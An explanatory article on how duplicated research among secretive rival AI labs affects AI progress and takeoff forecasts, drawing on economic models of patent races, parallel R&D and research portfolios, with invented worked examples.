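# Duplicated research across rival AI labs and its effect on overall AI progress

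## How research effort is counted and what duplication means

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train AI models at or near the best current performance. They pursue similar goals and keep much of their work secret, so two labs can do the same research without knowing it. Duplicated research is work that produces a result, positive or negative, that another lab already has or is about to have.

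The amount of duplicated research matters for forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI systems that do AI research speed up further AI progress. Forecasters often measure research effort by counting all the researchers in a field, as if they worked on one team. If much of their work repeats what a rival has done, this count overstates the research that moves the field forward. No one has measured the duplicated share directly, so the debate relies on theory and indirect evidence.

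### Why a second copy of a finding adds little

Economists use a thought experiment about factories to separate research from ordinary production. In *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, Jones (2019) imagines a firm that wants to make twice as many computers. It can build an identical factory with the same kinds of workers and machines, but it does not have to invent the computer again, because both factories can use the same design. Designs are nonrival, which means that any number of people can use one at the same time without using it up, while machines are rival because one person's use of a machine prevents others from using it.

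Once an idea is found, it can be reused without being found again, so repeating the research that produced it is nearly worthless. A firm that doubles all its inputs to production can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice. Trammell (2026), head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to research does not guarantee twice the output, because two papers describing the same new algorithm are no more valuable than one.

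In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) consider two teams that work on the same problem and produce results of quality x₁ and x₂. Society's benefit is max(x₁, x₂), the better of the two results, and not their sum, as it would be for the output of two factories. If the results are equally good, the second team's spending has added nothing. They concede that rediscoveries rarely match exactly, because the timing or the method of proof differs, but society still gains far more from the best version than from the others.

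All this assumes that everyone can use the first discovery. When a lab keeps a finding secret, a rival that rediscovers it benefits, and so do the rival's customers. But the rediscovery doesn't advance the best available technology unless the rival can combine the finding with something the first lab lacks. Takeoff forecasts are mostly about the best available technology, so the rediscovery matters little for them.

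### The growth equation

How much faster does a field move when more people join it? The usual tool is an equation from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to fit it to data, write it like this:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

For AI, A is the quality of software, meaning how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of computing power. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report on whether AI progress could feed on itself, counts almost everything except the chips as software, from training algorithms and data to the prompts and tools around a finished model. The left side of the equation is the rate at which A grows. On the right, I is research input and θ (theta) is a constant.

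The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling research input multiplies the pace by 2^λ, so the pace doubles if λ is 1 and rises by about 41% if λ is 0.5. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call a λ below 1 the "stepping on toes" effect, because more research effort brings more duplication, which lowers the average productivity of that effort. The duplication may be accidental, as when two researchers, unaware of each other, make the same improvement in inkjet printing, or intentional, as in a race to be first with a more powerful computer chip.

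Duplication is one of several causes of a low λ. New researchers may be less productive than existing ones, a possibility that Erdil and colleagues raise about research spending. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, no matter how many people are available to run them. A λ of 0.5 therefore does not mean that researchers repeat half their work.

The other exponent, β (beta), is the rate at which improvements get harder to find as technology advances. Each time A doubles, the growth rate produced by a fixed research input falls by a factor of 2^β.

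Dividing λ by β gives r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles. At r = 1, each doubling of quality takes twice as much research as the one before. Once AI systems do the research, better software means more research input, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In Forethought's toy example, one AI system writes one paper a month, and after two papers the same hardware can run two such systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems finish in a month and a half instead of two months, and progress accelerates. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows. Published estimates of r for AI-related software fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses this framework, and its conditions for accelerating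 progress are inequalities in λ and β.

Historical data can determine r without determining λ, because r is the ratio of λ to β. When research input and software quality both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of input. A field with λ = 1 and β = 1 would show the same r as a field with both at 0.5. The two fields would differ if the number of researchers suddenly jumped, as it might if AI systems took over the work. A tenfold jump would at first make progress ten times as fast in the first field but only about three times as fast in the second. Estimating λ separately takes much better data, and Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research input fits significantly better than the assumption that λ is zero, which would mean that effort makes no difference.

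Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count as research input, I. Bloom, Jones and colleagues use a simple version of the accounting, in which economic growth equals research productivity times the number of researchers. A headcount leaves out experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas, and it also depends on which researchers are included. Erdil and colleagues point out that for chess programs, one could count the people on the leading projects or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software, and that in a young field the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base. For AI, the narrow count might be one lab's staff, and the broad count the staff of every lab combined. The broad count equals effective research labor, the amount of non-repeating work those researchers deliver, only if no lab repeats another's work.

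### What a lab can repeat

A lab can repeat a rival's successful finding, failed experiment or training run, and these leave very different evidence. A successful finding tends to appear eventually in a paper or product, and outsiders can then ask which other labs had it.

Most failed experiments are never published. If five labs each test the same unpromising change to a training method, four of the tests teach the field nothing new, and there may be no public record of any of them. Dasgupta and Maskin noticed a similar gap in the history of science. The sociologist Robert Merton had collected cases of separate teams making the same discovery, which he called "multiples". Historians seldom record the teams that tried and failed, so a list of multiples understates how much effort was duplicated, though Dasgupta and Maskin thought not necessarily by a lot. The gap is presumably wider when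 labs keep their failures secret. Two failures by different routes are not duplicates in the same sense, since each rules something out.

A frontier training run is the large final computation that produces a leading model. Its size is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. It competes with experiments for the same chips but plays a different part in research, so Forethought treats the two as separate bottlenecks: limited computing power restricts how many experiments can run at once, while training a new generation of models can take months. Two labs that train similar models each pay the full cost of training, even though a finished model is a file that its owner could copy for almost nothing. Whether the second run is a waste depends on how similar the models are and what else the chips could have been used for.

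Deliberate replication should not be counted as waste, because a lab that reruns a published experiment to check the result gains confidence in it. Dasgupta and Maskin set aside independent confirmation in a footnote as "a different matter altogether".

Duplication is harder to identify when a lab is catching up with its rivals. The lab often ends up with findings they already have, but it starts with information the leader did not have, if only the knowledge that the problem has a solution. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor according to which, by the end of 1947, perhaps twenty-five organizations could have built one merely on learning that it was possible. A follower in that position skips many of the dead ends. Only the work it repeats counts as duplicated, and the work it saves is a spillover, a gain from research that another lab funded.

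### A model with five labs

A simple model with invented numbers shows how quickly repeats can pile up. Suppose that 100 findings are within reach this year, and that each of five labs independently has a 30% chance of making any given one. Each lab makes about 30 findings, for a total of about 150. The chance that all five miss a particular finding is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so together they make about 83 different findings. The other 67 or so are repeats.

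For N labs that each make a given finding with probability q in a year, the formulas are:

Share of findings that someone makes = 1 − (1 − q)^N

Duplicated share = 1 − [1 − (1 − q)^N] / (Nq)

The duplicated share is the fraction of all findings, counted lab by lab, that repeat another lab's finding. It depends heavily on how much of the reachable research each lab covers in a year (q), which no one has measured for AI. With five labs and q = 0.3, the duplicated share is about 45%. With q = 0.1, the five labs record 50 findings, of which 41 are distinct, so the duplicated share drops to about 18%.

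The model assumes that the labs work independently, that they share nothing and that every finding costs the same. Sharing would reduce duplication. Labs that follow the same hunches would repeat each other's work more than the formula implies. The formula counts findings, not dollars, so if the labs mostly repeat the cheap findings, the duplicated share of their spending is lower than 45%.

The calculation also assumes that all findings are equally hard. Suppose instead that each lab has a 60% chance of making each of half the findings and no chance of making the rest. Each lab still makes 30 findings on average, but about two-thirds of the finds are now repeats, because they all come from the same 50 findings. The duplicated share also depends on how long labs keep their findings secret. If they do so for two years instead of one, each lab's chance of making a given finding rises from 30%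 to 51%, and the duplicated share rises from 45% to 62%.

The model also produces a stepping-on-toes effect. With q = 0.3, going from five labs to ten raises the number of findings made from 83 to 97. This 17% gain for twice the effort corresponds to a λ of about 0.2. With q = 0.1, the number rises from 41 to 65, which corresponds to a λ of nearly 0.7. In the model, λ falls as the field gets more crowded, whereas the growth equation holds it constant, so each doubling of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion. Trammell finds a constant λ implausible at the extremes. He gives the example of adding more and more engineers to a robot factory, which will not double its productivity within ten minutes however many arrive.

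Duplication lowers λ only when the duplicated share grows with the number of researchers. If the labs repeated 45% of their findings no matter how many researchers they employed, progress would be slower at every size of workforce, but adding researchers would help by the same proportion as before. In the equation, this loss would change θ and leave λ the same.

### Four views

The disagreement over what duplication does to AI progress comes down to four views:

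- Rival labs waste much of their research, because secrecy makes each of them pay for findings, failures and training runs that another lab has already paid for.
- Parallel attempts speed discovery, because nobody knows beforehand which approach will work and several teams are more likely than one to hit on it early.
- The labs in effect draw on one shared pool of findings, because results leak from one to another before the others have spent much on repeating them.
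- Forecasts already account for duplication, because forecasters fit their models to years in which rival labs were repeating each other's work all along.

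## The view that rival labs waste much of their research

Around 1980, several economists studied races in which firms pursue the same discovery and only the first to make it gets the prize. They concluded that firms in such a race tend to spend too much, and that too many firms join. They called this a patent race, but the prize can be any large advantage that goes to the first to finish, such as the customers a lab attracts with the best model.

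### Why a new entrant ignores its rivals' losses

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, gave the standard version of this view. Each firm pays for its research up front, which gives it a constant daily chance of success. Spending more raises that chance, eventually with diminishing returns. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize, and the others get nothing.

When another firm joins the race to make a discovery, the discovery comes a little sooner on average, and society gains only the time saved. The firm stands to gain much more, because it will sometimes win the full prize when a rival would have made the discovery soon afterward. Most of that prize is money the rival would have received. The firm does not bear the rival's loss, so it decides whether to join by comparing its costs with everything it expects to win.

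A firm already in the race reasons the same way about its budget. Loury found that, for any given number of firms, each one spends more than is best for society. Free entry makes this worse, because firms keep joining until expected profit falls to zero. If very small research programs are inefficient, each firm also ends up too small to get the most progress per dollar.

In Loury's model, each firm spends less as rivals join, though the first success still comes earlier on average. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, let firms pay as they go instead of up front, and found that more rivalry makes each firm spend more. Their model seems to fit AI labs better, since labs pay for staff and chips month by month and can drop a project once a rival has released the result.

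Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) found in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* that competition in research can push innovation beyond the level that is best for society. They also found that firms may do their research too fast while taking too little risk.

### Nine labs where two would do

An example with invented numbers shows how large the waste can be. Suppose a discovery is worth 100, both to the lab that makes it and to society. A lab pays 10 to enter the race and then makes the discovery at a rate of 0.2 a year, so a lab working alone would need five years on average. The discount rate, the rate at which delay reduces the discovery's value, is 10% a year.

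Let V be the prize, F the entry cost, a the discovery rate of each lab, δ (delta) the discount rate and N the number of labs. The first success among N labs arrives at a rate of Na, which gives:

Expected value of the discovery today = V × Na / (Na + δ)

Expected profit of each lab = V × a / (Na + δ) − F

All the labs have the same chance of winning, so the second line is each lab's equal share of the first, minus the entry cost.

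| Labs | Expected value of the discovery | Total entry cost | Net value | Profit per lab | Expected wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | 10 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 20 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 30 | 55.7 | 18.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 90.9 | 50 | 40.9 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 94.7 | 90 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 95.2 | 100 | −4.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Net value is highest with two labs, but a third still expects to profit by joining. It pays 10 and expects to collect 28.6, for a gain of 18.6. Only 5.7 of the 28.6 is new value, created because the discovery tends to come sooner. The other 22.9 comes from the two labs already in the race, whose expected winnings fall from 40 to 28.6 each. Because the third lab spends 10 to add 5.7, total net value falls by 4.3.

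Labs keep joining for the same reason until there are nine, because a tenth would expect to lose money. With nine labs, net value has fallen from 60 to about 5, since nearly all of the discovery's benefit is spent on the race. But the expected wait has also fallen, from 2.5 years to less than seven months.

One objection is that inventors rarely capture the full value of what they invent. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) cites an estimate by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen that innovation returns about twice as much to society as to the innovator. If the discovery in the example were worth 200 to society and still 100 to the winner, the best number of labs would rise from two to three. Nine labs would be justified only if society gained about sixteen times the prize. Someone who expects enormous benefits from AI might accept that ratio, but someone who thinks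 its early arrival is dangerous would want fewer labs than the example suggests.

The example also assumes that no lab ever pulls ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) pointed out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that past research has no effect on a firm's current chance of success in the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde. They studied races in which experience accumulates and two firms would both lose money if they competed to the end. If the firm behind has no way to overtake, it drops out at once, even when the other's head start is tiny, so the firms don't duplicate research.

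A follower may stay in the race if it has hope of taking the lead. Fudenberg and colleagues found two reasons for such hope. Research may come in stages, so the follower might complete the next stage first, or firms may see each other's efforts only after a delay, so the follower can catch up before the leader responds. Frontier AI plausibly has both features. If so, secrecy leads labs to repeat each other's work and also gives trailing labs a reason to keep racing.

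### Wasted money and lost time

In the nine-lab example, the seven extra labs reduce net value by about 55 but bring the discovery forward by almost two years. A race can therefore waste a great deal of money while speeding up progress. Duplication can slow progress only if the labs draw on a fixed total of researchers and computing power, so that whatever goes into a crowded race is unavailable for other work.

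Suppose there are nine discoveries like the one in the example and a total budget of 180, which pays for 18 entries. The budget covers two of the discoveries with nine labs in each race, or all nine with two labs in each. The crowded plan yields about 1.7 discoveries in the first year, and the spread-out plan yields about 3. After five years, the totals are 2 and nearly 8.

This calculation assumes that every lab stays on the problem it started with. If a beaten lab could move to a new problem the next day without any setback, crowding would not slow progress. Nine labs would find each answer nine times as fast as one lab, and then all move on together. Hopenhayn and Squintani describe a model by Bryan and Lemus in which labs switch freely and don't duplicate effort. The best plan in that model is to put everyone on the most valuable problem, then everyone on the next. Crowding slows a fixed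 workforce only if switching sets labs back or their attempts overlap. Overlap seems likely in AI, where labs can unknowingly repeat each other's failed experiments. For those who think parallel search speeds discovery, the main question is how much a second attempt adds when it takes a different route.

The total resources available for AI research are nearly fixed over a few months, because most experienced researchers already have jobs and new chips take time to make. Over several years, though, the hope of winning brings in money and people that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

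The answer therefore depends on what would have happened without the rivalry. In the earlier model, one lab makes 30 of the 100 findings within reach, and five labs together make 83. If four of the labs exist only because of the race, rivalry has nearly tripled the number of findings. If the five labs would otherwise have been one organization, it could have made all 100 findings with resources left over.

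### Crowding into popular research areas

Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that the number of researchers is fixed, so too many cannot enter research as a whole, but too many can still work in some areas and too few in others. To isolate this problem, Hopenhayn and Squintani also assume that innovators receive the full social value of their discoveries.

Their simplest case has two researchers and two problems. In an invented example of it, one problem is worth 150 and the other 100. A researcher working alone on either has a 50% chance of solving it, and two working on the same one have a 75% chance. If both choose the more valuable problem, each expects half of 75% of 150, or about 56. Switching to the other problem would bring only 50, so both stay. Their combined expected value is 112.5, compared with 125 if they split up. They also solve 0.75 problems on average instead of one, so crowding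 does slow progress here.

With these odds, both researchers choose the more valuable problem whenever it is worth at least a third more than the other. But having both work on that problem is best for society only if it is worth at least twice as much as the other.

The losses grow over time. When someone solves a popular problem, everyone else working on it has to spend resources moving to a new one. Competitors also rush to solve valuable problems, while a planner would save some for later because they will still be valuable next year if nobody solves them now. Competitors have no reason to wait, since crowding has already evened out the returns across open problems. Rough calculations by Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that these losses can be orders of magnitude larger than those from the initial crowding. Under competition, all research together is worth only as much as if everyone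 worked on the least valuable problem that anyone solves.

Patents do not fix this, because they reward whoever solves a problem but give nobody ownership of it beforehand. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidizing the less profitable areas.

Hopenhayn and Squintani define a popular area as one with a high expected return per researcher. Such an area may offer many small improvements, but not necessarily the biggest breakthroughs. In AI, this could mean that several labs work out the same refinements to a shared training recipe while less fashionable approaches have too few researchers. This is an inference from the theory, as Hopenhayn and Squintani did not study AI labs. They also cite a contrasting result by Lee for very hard problems, which may attract too few researchers even when they are the most valuable.

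Firms can also duplicate too much work on a single problem. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, modeled two firms that choose between a traditional method and an innovative one that may not work. With patent protection, the firms duplicate more effort on the innovative method than they would as a cartel, unless both are equally good at exploiting it. Dasgupta and Stiglitz feared that competition might make firms too cautious, but it can also lead too many of them to pursue the same risky method.

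### What the labs would know if they pooled their findings

AI labs have some of the features that lead to wasted research in these models. They want many of the same customers, so the most profitable research for one lab is often the most profitable for its rivals. They have also become more secretive. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay, cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors.

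*A small observation about the AI arms race*, a short online post, considers a world in which most top labs publish nothing and guard their secrets well. The post suggests that the labs' combined insights might then produce significantly more capable models than any one lab's insights could. If labs decided to cooperate late in the race, they could therefore cause a sudden jump in capabilities. The post calls this "sort of plausible" and does not estimate the size of the jump.

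The five-lab model can put rough numbers on the idea. Pooling would give each lab all 83 findings, 2.8 times as many as it has now. In general, for N labs of equal size:

Findings in the pool / findings at one lab = N × (1 − duplicated share)

The gain from pooling is therefore largest when the labs have duplicated least. With a duplicated share of 18%, as in the earlier case with less overlap, the pool would be about four times one lab's stock. If each lab had a 90% chance of making any given finding, the duplicated share would be 78% and the pool would be only 1.1 times one lab's stock. It is therefore inconsistent to argue both that pooling would produce a big leap and that the labs already know nearly all the same things.

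Both complaints about secrecy can still be right at different times. In the case with 83 findings, each lab lacks 53 that some rival has. If secrecy lasted until all five labs had caught up, they would repeat about 265 findings without adding any to the pool. A big gap between the pool and what each lab has found therefore means that much of the duplication has yet to happen. How much of it happens depends on how fast findings leak. The value of the pool also depends on whether the findings can be combined, since two labs may have found different solutions to the same problem, and a model may be able to use only one.

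### Unpublished safety research

Secrecy is harder to defend for safety research, because the public and the other labs benefit when one lab's models are less dangerous. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that labs repeat each other's safety work too. If they do not share it, each lab needs its own team for every line of research. Outside researchers have to guess what the labs are doing, so they may repeat work a lab has already done, or avoid an obvious direction because they wrongly assume the labs are working on it.

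The evidence that labs withhold safety work is fairly good but mostly anecdotal. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had published most of its research on existential risks. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks. A researcher at Anthropic said staff were generally free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

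That effort suggests that much of the secrecy is not strategic. The essay concedes that lack of time and the modest novelty of many results probably explain most unpublished safety work. But a team that repeats a rival's experiment loses the same amount of time whether the rival hid the result or never got around to writing it up.

The essay's best evidence of deliberate hoarding comes from the self-driving car industry. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry in 2025 about why companies were reluctant to share crash data, and found that the companies saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. AI labs may have similar incentives, especially if regulation comes to favor whichever lab can already comply.

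Some of the repeated work may have value. A lab that develops a safety method itself may understand it better and use it more carefully than one that copies it from a paper. Some findings are also dangerous to publish, such as ways around the safeguards on a released model. Labs do share some information. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Based on public information, the agreement does not appear to cover the methods labs use to make their models safe, which safety teams would most need to share to avoid repeating each other's work.

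### A race between three AI labs

Patent-race models treat an early discovery as a benefit that may cost too much. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies similar reasoning to labs whose speed is dangerous. In the model, three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving first improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but faster work raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. Takeoff is the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. It lasts 18 months when the labs race, but would last 69 months under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximize their joint payoff.

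The reason is similar to Loury's. A lab that speeds up lowers its rivals' chances of winning but ignores their loss. It also considers only a third of the danger it adds. Under the common rule, all the labs arrive together, so going faster doesn't help any lab win the prize.

Gan measures the two effects by how much a month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the danger of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff, before a lab will accept it. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 0.083, compared with 0.0025 under the common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for 0.075 of the racing lab's figure. Takeoff is faster with more rivals, lasting about 28 months with two labs and just under 15 with four or five. In these comparisons, adding a lab doesn't reduce the others' computing power.

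The hazard and prize numbers are inputs to a scenario, so the months are not forecasts. Gan took the 18-month takeoff, and the 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper also assumes that the prize makes up half of the industry's value at the end of the race, and then adjusts how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds until racing labs choose to put half of their computing power into research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the cut in hazard that a racing lab demands falls from 0.083 to 0.017. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, labs don't choose that research share no matter how much an early arrival improves their odds.

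Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings at once. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. The model cannot test whether ending duplication would speed up AI, because Gan assumes that the shared frontier moves with the average of the labs' research, not the total. Three labs that pool their findings therefore advance no faster than one lab working alone that puts the same share of its computing power into this research. The model thus leaves out any gain from no longer repeating each other's work.

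If pooling let the three labs' research add up fully, the shared frontier would have three times the research computing power of one lab. A rough calculation using Gan's formula for the arrival date suggests this would shorten takeoff from 18 months to about 12.5, if each lab still put half of its computing power into research. But the labs might not keep up that effort once publication had removed the prize for being first. In the model, they would still aim for the slower, coordinated pace, so they would do less research instead of finishing sooner.

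## The view that parallel attempts speed discovery

A second team adds most when nobody can tell beforehand which approach will work. The US government faced that problem during the Second World War, when it needed nuclear material for an atomic bomb. It first backed five production methods, which in May 1942 it expected to cost about $100 million each, and took four into production. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recounts that the methods' rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favorites in December 1941, but they proved too difficult, and officials canceled the plant less than a year later.

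On this view, rival AI labs provide similar insurance. If one lab's approach fails, another's may work, and the field does not have to wait while someone starts again.

### Why two prototypes can cost less than one

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), a study for the research institute RAND, Nelson asked how many competing projects the US Air Force should run. Scherer retells an example from Nelson's 1961 article on the same subject. In it, the Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The design has a 40% chance of proving good. If it does, finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months; if not, it takes $100 million and 50 months.

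With two prototypes, the Air Force can drop the worse design instead of having to finish the only one it has. The table gives the results of several strategies under these assumptions.

| Strategy | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 40% | 90 | 58 |
| Two at once | 64% | 88 | 50.8 |
| Three at once | 78% | 90.8 | 46.5 |
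| Five at once | 92% | 103.9 | 42.3 |
| Up to three, one after another | 78% | 80.4 | 65.7 |
| Two rival firms that both finish | 64% | 180 | 50.8 |

The second prototype saves more money than it costs. Further prototypes raise the total cost but continue to bring the finish date forward. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the best number of prototypes is three. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

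Scherer objects that Nelson considered only prototypes built at the same time. The Air Force could build one, scrap it if the design is poor, and try again. With up to three tries, this is the cheapest strategy in the table and also the slowest. Parallel attempts mostly save time by spending more money, so Nelson's argument resembles the economics of races, in which rivalry also brings a discovery forward at a high cost.

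The savings in Nelson's example also depend on one customer stopping the losing projects. If two rival firms each build a prototype and finish whatever design they get, they spend $180 million between them, and the first fighter still takes 50.8 months. Nelson recommended parallel projects mainly for the early stages, when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. In AI, small-scale experiments are the closest thing to prototypes, and frontier training runs are the closest thing to full development. His reasoning therefore supports many labs testing ideas much more strongly than it supports each lab training its own frontier model.

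### Repeats that were worth the risk

Pankaj Tandon, another economist who studied rivalry in research, pointed out that work can turn out to be redundant and still have been worth starting. Suppose five labs each have an independent 30% chance of solving a problem. The fifth lab raises the chance that someone solves it from 76% to 83%. If the fifth lab succeeds, there is a 76% chance that at least one other lab has too, so its work will usually look redundant in hindsight. But nobody could have known that when the work began. Society gains on average from the fifth lab's attempt if the solution is worth more than about 14 times the cost of the attempt.

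Scherer simulated a similar problem as a game of darts. A dartboard has 100 cells, each with a payoff. Most payoffs are small and a few are huge. A second dart in the same cell earns nothing. If each throw costs $6,000, a player with perfect aim would throw 22 darts on average, one at each cell worth more than $6,000. A player who cannot aim did best with 50 throws, even though about ten would be expected to land in cells already hit. The results were erratic because they depended so much on the few huge payoffs, and at $8,000 a throw the best number was only 20. Still, a player who cannot aim can do well to throw more darts than one with perfect aim, even though not knowing where to throw leads to some repeats.

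As in the earlier examples of crowding, the fifth lab's work on this problem is harder to justify if it could work on something else. It raises the chance of solving this problem by 7 percentage points, but working alone on another of the same difficulty could raise the chance of solving that one by 30. To justify the fifth lab's work, solving the crowded problem would have to be more than four times as valuable, perhaps because other research depends on it.

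### How many independent attempts five labs amount to

These calculations assume that the labs' chances of success are independent. If labs tend to choose the same approach, they succeed or fail together, and each extra lab adds less.

Let p be each lab's chance of success, N the number of labs and ρ (rho) the share of problems on which they all make the same bet. When they do, all the labs together are no better than one, so the chance of success is p. When they choose independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N, as in the earlier five-lab model. Overall:

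P = ρp + (1 − ρ) × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

Here P is the chance that at least one lab succeeds. For two labs, the formula agrees with a model by Dasgupta and Maskin, in which ρ is the correlation between the two projects. If five labs each have a 30% chance of success, and they make the same bet half the time and independent bets the other half, P is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 83%, or about 57%.

The effective number of attempts, n, is the number of independent attempts that would give the same chance of success. Setting 1 − (1 − p)^n equal to P and solving for n gives:

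n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the five labs that make the same bet half the time, n = ln(0.434) / ln(0.7), or about 2.3. The rest of the table uses the same invented 30% chance.

| Share of problems on which all five labs make the same bet | Chance that someone succeeds | Effective number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 5.0 |
| 10% | 78% | 4.2 |
| 25% | 70% | 3.4 |
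| 50% | 57% | 2.3 |
| 75% | 43% | 1.6 |
| 100% | 30% | 1.0 |

Adding labs does little to make up for overlap. If each lab has a 30% chance of success and all of them make the same bet half the time, ten labs are equivalent to about 2.8 independent attempts, and adding more labs never raises the figure above about 2.9. Less effort is wasted on harder problems. If each lab has a 5% chance of success, five labs with the same overlap are equivalent to about 2.9 independent attempts, because labs working independently on a hard problem rarely succeed more than once.

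If every lab makes a fresh attempt each year, one lab alone takes 3.3 years on average to solve the problem. Five independent labs take 1.2 years, and five labs that make the same bet half the time take 1.8 years.

Labs can do even better by deliberately choosing different approaches than by choosing independently. Dasgupta and Maskin note that in basic research there is sometimes only one right approach, though no one knows which. Suppose there are five candidates and exactly one works. If five labs each choose at random, there is a 67% chance that at least one picks it. That chance rises to 100% if each lab takes a different approach and falls to 20% if they all take the same one.

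### Why rivals choose projects that are too alike

Dasgupta and Maskin compared the projects that two competing firms would choose with the pair that would be best for society, and found that the competitors' projects are too alike. When a firm moves away from its rival's approach, the rival becomes more likely to succeed where the firm fails. Society benefits from that success, but the firm earns nothing from it and so has too little reason to choose a different approach.

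They called this conclusion tentative, and most of their analysis assumes that the winner takes the whole prize. They also warned against concluding from repeated discoveries alone that projects are too similar, since even the best set of projects will produce some repeats.

Merging the rivals would not necessarily help. *The road not taken*, a later model of research portfolios, finds that a merger reduces both duplication and the variety of projects that firms develop, while more intense competition reduces duplication and increases variety. These results are compatible with Dasgupta and Maskin's, because rivals could try more approaches than a merged firm but still fewer than would be best. The effect of combining the AI labs would therefore depend partly on how many approaches the combined lab dropped.

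### Better solutions and independent confirmation

Parallel attempts can also raise the quality of the best solution. Suppose each lab's solution gets a random score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. One lab averages 50, the best of two averages 67, and the best of five averages 83. The gains from extra attempts can be much larger when a few results are worth far more than the rest. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations brought in 48% to 93% of all profits in the samples he and a colleague studied.

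Secrecy limits this benefit, because a lab that can use only its own solutions will not have the best of five for every part of its model.

A second result can also be valuable because it confirms the first. Suppose that 30% of proposed changes to a training method help, and that a lab's test gives the right answer 80% of the time. After one positive test, the chance that the change helps is about 63%. After a second, independent positive test, it is about 87%. These numbers are invented, but AI developers seem to need the confirmation. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The reports made 73 claims of novelty in architecture or training. Only 19 came with a controlled test, which compares results with and without the new feature while keeping model size and training data the same.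 Another 34 had no comparison.

AI models did the coding for that study, and a third model settled 33 of the 73 claims, so the exact counts are uncertain. But Türkoğlu also cites Narang and colleagues, who tested many proposed changes to the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. Most of the changes did not improve performance in one shared implementation. A lab that repeats a rival's experiment may therefore learn that the original gain depended on something else. The field benefits only if someone sees both results, because two labs that secretly run the same test each remain at 63%.

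### How alike the labs' choices are

Those who argue that labs build AI in much the same way point out that the labs train deep neural networks, nearly always transformers, to predict the next word in text from across the internet, and release them to the public as chatbots. Earlier AI researchers were split between deep learning, hand-written symbolic rules and evolutionary methods. If today's shared approach has a fundamental limit, five labs may all run into it.

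The designs of published models fit this argument fairly well. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, finds DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 strikingly similar in structure to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Türkoğlu looked at the code for language models in a widely used Hugging Face library. Of the 48 architectures added in 2025, 39 took at least two of their three core components from another model, most often Meta's Llama, compared with 2 of 15 in 2023. Part of the increase arose because the library's programmers began, around 2024, to write new models as edits of older ones. Türkoğlu does not try to separate this effect from real convergence in design.

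Training methods may be converging too, though the evidence is weaker. *At the base, the architecture wars are over*, a 2026 commentary, claims that open releases quickly adopted two methods as defaults, training with low-precision numbers to save computing power and training models to predict several words at a time. But outsiders cannot check most of what goes into a model. In Türkoğlu's sample, one report in 40 disclosed the mix and amount of its training data and the computing power used.

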